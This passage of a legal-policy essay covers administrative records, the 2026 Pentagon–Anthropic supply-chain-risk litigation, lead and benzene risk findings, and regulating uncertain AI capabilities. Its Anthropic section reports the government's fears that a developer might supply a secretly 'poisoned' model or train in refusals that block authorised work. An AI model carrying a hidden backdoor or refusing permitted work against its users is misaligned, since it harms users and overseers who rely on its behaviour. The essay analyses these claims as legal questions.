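The census challengers read the 12,000 pages because the government agreed to add them to the record, so the Supreme Court never had to decide whether such papers always belong there. Agencies usually argue that they do not, relying on the deliberative-process privilege, which lets the government withhold advice, recommendations and discussions that preceded a decision. The theory is that officials will not give frank advice if they expect an opponent to read it out in court. The privilege does not cover purely factual material.

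A party that claims a privilege must normally produce a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the ground for withholding it. In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019), decided two months before the census ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) excused agencies from doing this for deliberative papers. Oceana, a conservation group, was challenging how the government counts fish that crews catch and then discard, and wanted internal papers on how officials had weighed the science. The court held that deliberative papers are immaterial unless the challenger shows bad faith or improper behaviour, so they are not part of the record and the agency need not list them. The agency only has to certify that the record is complete, which the court treated as a formal assurance that the agency had assessed the papers before excluding them. A challenger can still ask for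 more after making a "substantial showing" that something is missing.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted the same rule in 2023 in *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*, a case about logging near a lake in Oregon. It reasoned that a court judges an agency on the reasons the agency gave, so papers written to help the decision-maker choose are ordinarily irrelevant. The court amended its opinion in 2024 to clarify that judges can check whether a paper really is deliberative and, in appropriate circumstances, order the agency to list the papers it left out.

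Judge Berzon and three colleagues wanted a larger panel to rehear the case. She wrote that the rule allows agencies to "sanitize the record". She argued that *Morgan* and *Overton Park* restrict the questioning of officials after a decision, but do not justify removing documents the officials had before they decided. She also found the exception for bad faith close to useless, because a challenger needs evidence of bad faith to see the documents, and that evidence is usually in the documents. Without a log, the challenger depends on leaks or careless public statements.

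The census case supports Berzon's position. Ross's first record showed little sign of pretext, and the challengers' breakthrough came from a second memo that the government chose to file. Under the *Oceana* rule, an agency that did not file such a memo could probably have withheld its emails too.

### Exposure and candour

Disclosure has exposed false or incomplete accounts. The trial judge in the census case held that the added pages were enough on their own to prove pretext. Berzon also describes a Nevada case in which the Bureau of Land Management assumed any document its staff had not saved to the case file was deliberative, so nobody examined some 6,000 to 8,000 emails before excluding them. She treats this as an honest mistake and says it would never have emerged if the court had not ordered a log.

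The effect on candour is harder to observe, because nobody can count the objections that employees chose not to write down. The judges in *Oceana* and *Blue Mountains* did not try to measure it, since they excluded the papers as irrelevant, not to protect candour. Berzon's older examples suggest that disclosure does not silence everyone. Judges in the western states had been reading staff emails in environmental cases for years, including emails in which aviation officials raised concerns about a planned runway. Commerce officials in 2017 also wrote enough to defeat their Secretary's case. Neither example shows how much more officials would have written if they had been sure of secrecy.

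Freedom-of-information law puts more of the burden on the agency. An agency that withholds deliberative papers from a member of the public must list them and justify withholding each one. According to a 2022 ruling quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, it must also show concretely how releasing that type of paper would impede its deliberations. Berzon asks why someone suing the agency should get less. Her question is hard to answer, because officials who know that the public can request their papers already can't be certain the papers will stay secret.

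### Drafts and dissent in a deployment decision

An AI developer that decides to release a model has no administrative record, and the deliberative-process privilege belongs to governments. If someone sues the company over the model, a court can often order it to produce its employees' messages, apart from confidential legal advice. What remains open is whether whoever reviews a deployment justification should see drafts, internal dissent and staff messages as a matter of course. (Commercial secrets raise a separate problem.)

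If all of these belonged to the record, a reviewer could find out whether managers had fixed the release date before the safety tests finished, or had told someone to find an argument for a decision they had already made. But some employees would then raise their doubts by phone, some would copy in a lawyer to make the exchange confidential, and others would write mainly to protect themselves. If none of these belonged to the record, employees could write bluntly, but a company could overrule a serious objection without any outsider knowing. An employee who expected that might not bother to write the objection down.

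It would be better to treat documents differently according to why people wrote them. Test results should go in the record regardless of what they show, since even the privilege does not protect facts. A formal objection should go in too, with the company's answer, because an employee who submits one knows that a reviewer will read it. Drafts and chat messages could stay out by default, so that people can discuss ideas freely. The company should still have to describe what it withheld, at least by category, and a reviewer should be able to demand the messages on reasonable suspicion that the stated reason is false. If the reviewer first had to make a strong showing of bad faith, they would need the messages to make it, which is the problem Berzon described.

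## Anthropic and the US government in 2026: reasons for treating an AI company as a risk

In August 2026, the judge who in March had temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a risk held in her final ruling that the designation was unlawful and that the reasons for it looked like a pretext. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had made under a different statute on the same day as the first. The two cases had overlapping facts, and both courts had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it can treat an AI company as a danger.

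### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

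That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

The Pentagon held that elected officials and military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to use lawful weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, denied any interest in mass surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Officials also had two specific grievances. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, reported that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.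 An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. He presented both limits as based on knowledge of how the model fails and said he was not second-guessing military operations. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

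Neither position is unusual in a negotiation, and a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. Hegseth instead gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

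### Two designations on one day

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no business dealing with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He made the formal designations on 3 March.

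One rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security computer systems. Congress passed it in 2010 over concerns about attacks through the global supply chain. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. The other rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 supply-chain security act. Its definition is wider because it refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and includes anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt how it works. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls that law rarely used.

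Because of the two statutes, Anthropic also had to sue in two courts. A company can challenge a section 3252 designation before an ordinary trial judge, but it must bring a section 4713 challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. According to Anthropic's opening brief in the D.C. Circuit (2026), the written determination was dated 3 March but reached the company on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

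### The California judgment

On 27 August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had denied it a hearing. She also found that the section 3252 designation violated the statute and was arbitrary and capricious.

The government's entire analysis was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March. Its main claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The administrative record contained no explanation of how it could do this. Anthropic submitted sworn evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model does not change. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and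 outside cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it.

The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the department feared Anthropic might supply a secretly "poisoned" new version. According to Lawfare, the government also worried about undisclosed guardrails that applied the company's private morality.

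Judge Lin accepted that a new version of an opaque model could contain something harmful, but the same was true of every such model and of many suppliers' ordinary software. In the memo, Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that officials no longer trusted it, mainly because of its contract terms and its statements to the press. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on its terms; a saboteur would be more likely to accept the contract and say nothing.

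The Secretary also had to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. Hegseth repeated the statutory phrase, and his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed no alternatives. Yet there was an obvious one. Lin had pointed out in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In August the government's lawyers replied that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. That argument was not in Michael's memo, and Lin noted that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. NHTSA lost the airbag case because of a similar omission, but here Congress had specifically told the department to consider alternatives.

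The department also broke its own regulation, which requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The government called these errors harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin replied that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. That is doubtful given what he had announced on 27 February, but accepting the government's argument would excuse an official from the required procedure because he had made up his mind early.

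The dates of the government's documents supported the argument that its stated reasons were a pretext. Apart from papers written for the lawsuit, nearly all the documents it offered in support of the designation dated from 2 or 3 March, after Hegseth had announced it. The exception was a contractor's background report from 26 February, which Lin found contained no evidence of the alleged risks.

In reply, the government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ruled for the Biden administration over its decision to end a programme that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico. Officials had wanted to end the programme before they wrote their reasons, and the Court did not hold that preference against them. Lin distinguished the case on timing. The officials in *Biden v. Texas* had considered the question once before and then spent six weeks on the challenged decision, which the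 Supreme Court thought was long enough for a genuine reconsideration. Michael produced his memo one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation the day after that.

Speed alone proves little, because Michael had been negotiating with Anthropic for three months and could have known the facts well. If the risk arose because the talks broke down, one would also expect the paperwork to date from then. But the earlier negotiating emails contained no discussion of a supply-chain risk, and neither did anything else in several years of dealings between Anthropic and federal agencies.

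Michael was also still negotiating on 4 March, the day after the designation, when he emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government had left that email out of the administrative record. Lin admitted it under the bad-faith exception, which she said the record had already satisfied, and added that she would have reached the same result without the email. In the census case, too, the official papers provided the grounds for considering other evidence.

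The government had told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If the department believed that, it is hard to see why Michael was trying to sign a contract. The email might look innocent if signing would have removed the risk, but by the government's account it would not have.

Lin decided to cancel the designation and bar the government from enforcing it. She rejected the government's request for remand without vacatur because the designation's defects were not only procedural. The department remained free to stop buying Claude.

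Thayer (2026), who writes for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief on the government's side in Washington, agrees with Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that national security cannot end judicial review. Thayer objects, however, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but Lin objected to the much larger step of labelling the company a potential saboteur.

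### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The Washington judges had been more receptive to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict". But NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes them as saying that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply-chain risk under section 4713. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg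 Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that section 4713 requires a finding of malice, which Hegseth had not made. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The quotations come from myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report.

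Anthropic says it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might change Claude's design to block work that the department considered authorised and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. For the majority, it was still enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

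The majority also relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. In the California case, the only such episode the government cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. It also pointed to the executive's questions about the military operation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the opinion on fears that Anthropic might cause "some other disastrous action". The same words appear in Michael's memo, so the Washington judges seem to have given weight to a document that Lin found almost empty.

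The majority's argument is better than its reliance on that memo suggests. A buyer cannot find every refusal a developer has trained into a model by inspecting its internal numbers, and tests cover only the situations that testers think of. Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about which military uses were acceptable, so the department had more reason to wonder how the next version would behave than it had with a supplier that had accepted its terms. Lin's observation that all such models are opaque doesn't fully answer the majority's argument.

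The difficulty is how far the argument reaches. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. If an openly declared refusal is manipulation, the department could designate almost any of them after a disagreement about terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on roughly this point. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which was the majority's view and would leave her with little to dissent from.)

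The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and prohibit contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not extend to the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as open in mid-November. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's temporary order of March, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create a risk for contractors that rely on Claude.

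### Different statutes or different scrutiny

The courts disagreed largely because the statutes are worded differently, so both could be right about the definition of a supply-chain risk. A company that openly builds refusals into its product is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but easier to describe as a person who may manipulate the product. The majority stressed this difference and said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

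The courts also reviewed different acts. Lin reviewed the President's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. Both announcements attacked the company's ideology, and she relied heavily on that language in finding that the government was punishing speech. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work, so a different answer on free speech does not necessarily contradict hers.

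The rulings on the right to a hearing are harder to reconcile. In August the D.C. Circuit had held that the Pentagon must normally give a business notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. That case concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Judge Lin followed the ruling, but the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's similar claim a month later. Section 4713 may partly explain the rejection, because it allows shortened procedures for urgent national-security interests. Anthropic had also received a decision on reconsideration in June, before the court ruled. Neither fact explains why the matter was urgent when the Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's product for up to six months.

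The rest of the difference comes from how closely the judges examined the evidence. Lin looked for an "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would interfere, and asked how it could technically do so. She also counted against the government its lack of evidence that its own testing would miss a harmful change. The majority in Washington asked whether the department's fear was reasonable, and accepted Anthropic's theoretical ability to influence future versions as a basis for it. Lin treated the abandoned claim about deployed models as a sign of pretext, while the majority upheld the designation on the remaining grounds.

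Both courts deferred to the government on national security, so they disagree about how much the government must show before a court defers. The April order suggests that the war affected the Washington judges' answer, although they were then deciding only whether to suspend the designation temporarily. Some deference is sensible on questions about future behaviour, since nobody can prove what a company will train its next model to do. Deference is much less sensible on whether Anthropic can switch off a deployed model, because that question had a definite answer, which the department could have found by asking.

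### What a regulator's file on a model must contain

Before a regulator announces a restriction on an AI model, it should have on file a technical account of how that model could cause the harm the statute describes. The account should cover what the developer can change and when, which tests would detect the change, and why a milder measure would not be enough. The regulator should show the developer the account, give it a chance to correct it, and keep the developer's answer in the file.

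The Pentagon had no such account. If an engineer had written one in February and sent it to Anthropic, the department would probably have had to drop the claim about mid-operation shutdowns after Anthropic replied. It would then have had to ask whether Claude's trained-in refusals were reason enough for a designation, and whether it could buy another model instead. Two judges in Washington accepted the argument from refusals, and more people might have done so if the department had started with it.

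## Leaded petrol and benzene: risk findings when the science is uncertain

The judges who upheld the Pentagon's second designation of Anthropic asked whether the department's fear was reasonable. Fifty years earlier, the same court had to decide how much evidence EPA needed before it could limit lead in petrol. The court ruled for EPA, although no study in the record of more than 10,000 pages proved that lead from exhausts, by itself, had made anyone ill. Four years later, the Supreme Court ruled against another agency, which had acted on similarly incomplete evidence about benzene.

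### Lead from exhausts

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to stop engines knocking, and by the 1970s about 90 per cent of American petrol contained it. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts, or that cars produced about 90 per cent of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food, and small children in old housing eat flakes of leaded paint. Lead does the same harm whatever its source, so researchers could hardly isolate the effect of exhaust fumes.

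The Clean Air Act let EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 EPA found "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Refiners and makers of lead additives sued. A D.C. Circuit panel struck the rule down 2–1, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule 5–4 in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

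The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual or at least probable harm. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, disagreed, noting that a hurricane can endanger a town and leave it unscathed. He reasoned that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify regulation, as can a large chance of a lesser one. He also thought that judging exhaust lead in isolation made no more sense than measuring the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose, so he let EPA consider it together with the lead people already absorbed.

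EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level, although public health officials recognised unequivocal poisoning only at 80. It calculated that a typical man on a typical diet would reach 40 within a year if the air contained 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, as it did in parts of several large cities. Comparisons within cities, where diets were more alike, showed a link between lead in the air and lead in the blood, though comparisons between cities showed no consistent link. In Albany, prisoners volunteered to live in a chamber with about 10 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air. Their average blood lead rose from about 20 micrograms to 37 in 18 weeks, while that of a control group barely changed.

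The companies objected that even these prisoners had stayed below 40. Wright answered that the companies were complaining because the researchers had stopped before poisoning anyone. He accepted that no single study was conclusive, but held that an agency may rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies", though not on "hunches or wild guesses". He added that, on the same record, the court might well have upheld a decision not to regulate.

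Judge Wilkey, dissenting, cited doubts from elsewhere in the government. The health department had written that there was no firm evidence that lead from petrol harmed the general public, and the White House science office saw no correlation between lead in the air and in the blood at ordinary levels. EPA issued its final scientific paper on the same day as the rule, and those departments never commented on it. This is the dissent's best point, because a court that defers to one agency's expertise should have some reason for discounting that of the others. But the health department had also conceded that petrol might add to the body's total lead and leave people with less reserve against poisoning from other sources, which was essentially EPA's theory. In 1977 Congress adopted wording close to Wright's reading, and EPA later relied on that wording for its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases.

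### Bazelon and Leventhal on technical files

Two judges in the *Ethyl* majority disagreed about how a court should handle such a file. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought the original three-judge panel was wrong to weigh the medical data itself. He argued that judges of opposing views could always produce plausible but simplistic assessments of a study, and he called review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. He thought a court would do more good by insisting on procedures that exposed the agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, and on an organised file that showed when each study arrived and who had a chance to comment on it. EPA's file did not show this, and Bazelon would ordinarily have sent a rule back for that reason.

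Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Bazelon seemed to be proposing that courts not review the substance of agency decisions at all. He argued that Congress had given agencies wide powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. Judges already learn the technology they need for patent cases, he said, and they need to learn less when they only have to decide whether an agency was rational. If the records became too difficult for judges, Congress could create specialised courts. Until then, he thought judges should exercise restraint in reviewing agencies but should not abdicate that role.

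Neither judge wanted courts to settle scientific disputes, but they disagreed about whether generalist judges could study the evidence without being drawn into doing so. The panel's ruling suggests that Bazelon was right to worry. But his alternative, relying on good procedures, still depends on judges being able to study the evidence in this way. Good procedures bring out objections, but someone must then decide whether the agency has answered them, and a judge who has not studied the science can check only that the agency replied.

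The Supreme Court rejected much of Bazelon's approach in 1978. In *Vermont Yankee*, a dispute about nuclear licensing, it held that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than Congress requires.

### The benzene limit

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets exposure limits for American workplaces. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had very little evidence about exposures below 10. The only such evidence came from a Dow Chemical study, which found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 parts per million. Dow's researchers declined to treat this as proof. The three had probably handled other carcinogens, and no one among more heavily exposed workers had died of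 leukaemia.

OSHA relied instead on a general policy. It presumed that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless industry proves otherwise, and it read its statute as requiring the lowest limit that industry could meet without being ruined. An industry witness calculated that existing exposures would kill at most two workers in 30,000 every six years. OSHA rejected his estimate but offered none of its own. It said only that the benefits of the new limit were "likely" to be "appreciable". By OSHA's figures, employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, and about 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

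*Safety Law-Occupational Safety and Health-The Benzene Case* recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens remarked at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." He then wrote the main opinion striking down the benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). It was a plurality opinion, with three justices joining all or most of it. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic policy choice to OSHA.

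The statute covered standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. Before lowering the limit, OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure to benzene at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk. Stevens left open whether OSHA would then have to weigh costs against benefits.

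Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be a significant risk. But he thought a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. He said the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and that OSHA should decide in the first instance where to draw the line between these two points.

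Stevens's two figures measure different kinds of exposure, though later readers often treat them as the ends of a single scale. One in a billion is the risk of dying of cancer from one drink of chlorinated water, while one in a thousand is the risk of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour that contains benzene. Someone who had five drinks of that water a day for seventy years would have about 128,000 drinks, and if the risks add up, the lifetime odds would be roughly one in 8,000. That is much closer to the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. An agency that uses his figures has to say whether it means the risk per exposure, per year or per lifetime.

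By the same arithmetic, two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years amounts to about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career. If OSHA had accepted the industry's figure, explained that it was an upper estimate, and judged the risk significant, its finding might have survived. Stevens considered whether OSHA had meant that two lives every six years were worth saving, but concluded that it had made no such finding. The rule the Court had applied against the SEC in 1943 barred it from making the finding for OSHA.

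Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the plurality had invented the requirement and had put the burden of medical uncertainty on workers. When nobody can estimate a risk, an agency that must first show the risk is significant may have to wait until people die before it can act. Stevens denied this, saying that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit to learn whether it had set the limit too high. His answer is persuasive for benzene, which had decades of data behind it, but less so for newer hazards. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) suggests that the demand for numbers may be a problem for some aspects of climate change, such as its economic effects.

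In 1987 OSHA adopted a limit of 1 part per million after all, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. OSHA has also decided against a rule because the evidence did not meet the threshold. Medical experts agreed that cottonseed dust had some biological effect and recommended health checks for the workers, but in 1985 OSHA found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" to lower exposure limits, according to a brief from the U.S. Department of Justice.

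The lead and benzene rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest. American courts apply the words of each statute rather than a general precautionary principle like the EU's, and "will endanger" in the lead statute allows earlier action than "reasonably necessary" in the benzene one. Yet both opinions used the phrase "significant risk", and both allowed an agency to act without scientific certainty. EPA had found such a risk by weighing studies of the exposures it was concerned about, whereas OSHA had inferred from harm at high doses that some risk must remain at low ones, and never said how large that risk was.

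### Deference at the frontier

Three years after the benzene ruling, the Court was far more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, had told its licensing boards to assume that long-lived waste in permanent storage would release no radioactivity, although no permanent store existed. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), Justice O'Connor upheld the assumption, writing for all eight justices who took part. The commission had discussed the uncertainty openly, and its estimates elsewhere in the analysis were cautious. She wrote that a reviewing court "must generally be at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc*).

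Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, also writes that courts defer most on scientific questions. Critics think this deference has gone too far, and an article in the Environmental Law Reporter (2001) argues that it distorts agencies' incentives. An agency has a reason to describe a policy choice as a scientific prediction if judges will then review it less closely. But O'Connor distinguished predictions from "simple findings of fact", and deference to a prediction does not excuse an agency from explaining it. Eighteen days after O'Connor's opinion, the same Court ruled against the car safety agency for never discussing airbags.

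A lower court had been much stricter that April. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had banned a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the agency's evidence included tests showing higher formaldehyde levels in insulated homes and complaints from residents. For cancer, it relied mainly on a study in which rats breathing about 15 parts per million of formaldehyde developed nasal tumours. CPSC used a statistical model to estimate from these results how many cancers the foam would cause in people.

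The federal appeals court for several southern states cancelled the ban in *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) because the ban lacked the substantial evidence the statute required. The judges thought a single experiment on about 240 rats could not support such a precise estimate. If twenty more or fewer rats had developed tumours, the predicted risk to people would have changed drastically. They also objected that many of the measured homes belonged to people who had already complained, so the readings might not be typical.

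The CPSC asked for a rehearing, arguing that a New York University study had closely corroborated the rat results and that the court had wrongly demanded precise estimates of cancer risk. The ruling stood, although regulators later based their formaldehyde assessments on the same rat data. The CPSC lost partly because its number looked more exact than its data, whereas OSHA had lost for declining to give a number. Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it is safer, though the CPSC would still have needed better measurements from ordinary homes.

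The unanswered comment in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the ozone case, was about an engineering model. EPA had chosen the most cost-effective controls for 23 states. Twelve of them then dropped out, and the U.S. Supreme Court found that EPA had not explained whether the same controls still made sense for the rest. Justice Gorsuch accepted that there might be a reason, but wrote that "if there is an explanation, it does not appear in the final rule" (quoted by Gibson Dunn (2024)).

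Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought EPA's method did not depend on how many states took part, because the agency had set its cost thresholds using data on types of plant and equipment. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, she also argued that the Court, not the commenters, was the first to state the objection clearly. The majority had not found the emission limits unreasonable, yet its order would leave upwind states free to pollute their neighbours for several years. According to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Blocks EPA ‘Good Neighbor’ Ozone Emission Rule*, she faulted the majority for not fully engaging with the "voluminous record".

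Barrett's complaint is close to Leventhal's. A judge can notice a missing answer without understanding ozone, but has to understand the model to know whether the answer was obvious from it. If she read the file correctly, EPA lost a rule because it left out a paragraph. That is a severe consequence, though EPA could easily have avoided it, since it knew before finishing the rule that some states might drop out.

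### Inconclusive tests of a dangerous capability

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI treated it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework, as a precaution. This was the first launch OpenAI had treated that way, and it did not claim to have shown that the model had reached that level.

A company can choose to add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger. Under a statute like OSHA's, a regulator that wanted to impose them on an unwilling developer would have to find that the model more likely than not poses a significant risk. Saying only that the danger cannot be ruled out is close to what OSHA said about low doses of benzene, and it would leave the developer to prove that the model was safe. Even a small chance of a very destructive attack could be a significant risk, so the regulator would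 not have to find that a serious attack is more likely than not. It could combine several inconclusive tests, as EPA did with lead, but it should say which attackers the model would help, by how much, and roughly how likely serious damage is.

A finding of no significant risk needs the same care. In *Ethyl*, Wright accepted that uncontrolled variables in a population study are more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one. Capability tests can similarly miss a real ability, because a model may fail when testers give it poor instructions or too little time. Success is stronger evidence, since a model that breaks into a realistic test network has shown that it can. A regulator that relies on failed attempts should therefore explain why a determined attacker would do no better than the testers. If it cannot, it could still allow the release but require the developer to monitor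 for misuse, much as Stevens suggested medical tests for workers exposed to benzene below the limit.

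## The asbestos ban: cost-benefit analysis in court

In the benzene case, the Supreme Court left open whether OSHA had to weigh the costs of a limit against its benefits. Congress had largely settled that question for industrial chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The Act let EPA restrict or ban a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but required EPA to consider the economic consequences and choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. EPA tested this power on asbestos and lost in court in 1991, mainly because of flaws in its cost-benefit analysis.

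### Ten years of rulemaking

EPA announced in 1979 that it might act on asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre found in brakes, pipes and roofing. Few people disputed the danger. By the time EPA proposed a ban in 1986, scientists estimated that asbestos caused 3,300 to 12,000 cancers a year in the United States, nearly all of them fatal. The agency reviewed more than a hundred studies and compiled a 45,000-page record. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted future benefits (counted them for less than present ones), and cost $450 million to $800 million.

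Part of the delay came from a dispute inside the government, which Rothschild (2023) reconstructs from the archives in *Unreasonable Risk*. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wanted EPA to put a money value on each life, to discount future benefits at 10 per cent a year, and to analyse about thirty uses of asbestos separately. EPA staff objected on principle to pricing lives. Representative John Dingell investigated OMB's conduct, and OMB eventually let the rule go ahead. Rothschild argues that this support from Congress may have hurt EPA in court, because the agency then documented industry's costs at length and did little to quantify the benefits.

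### The Fifth Circuit's objections

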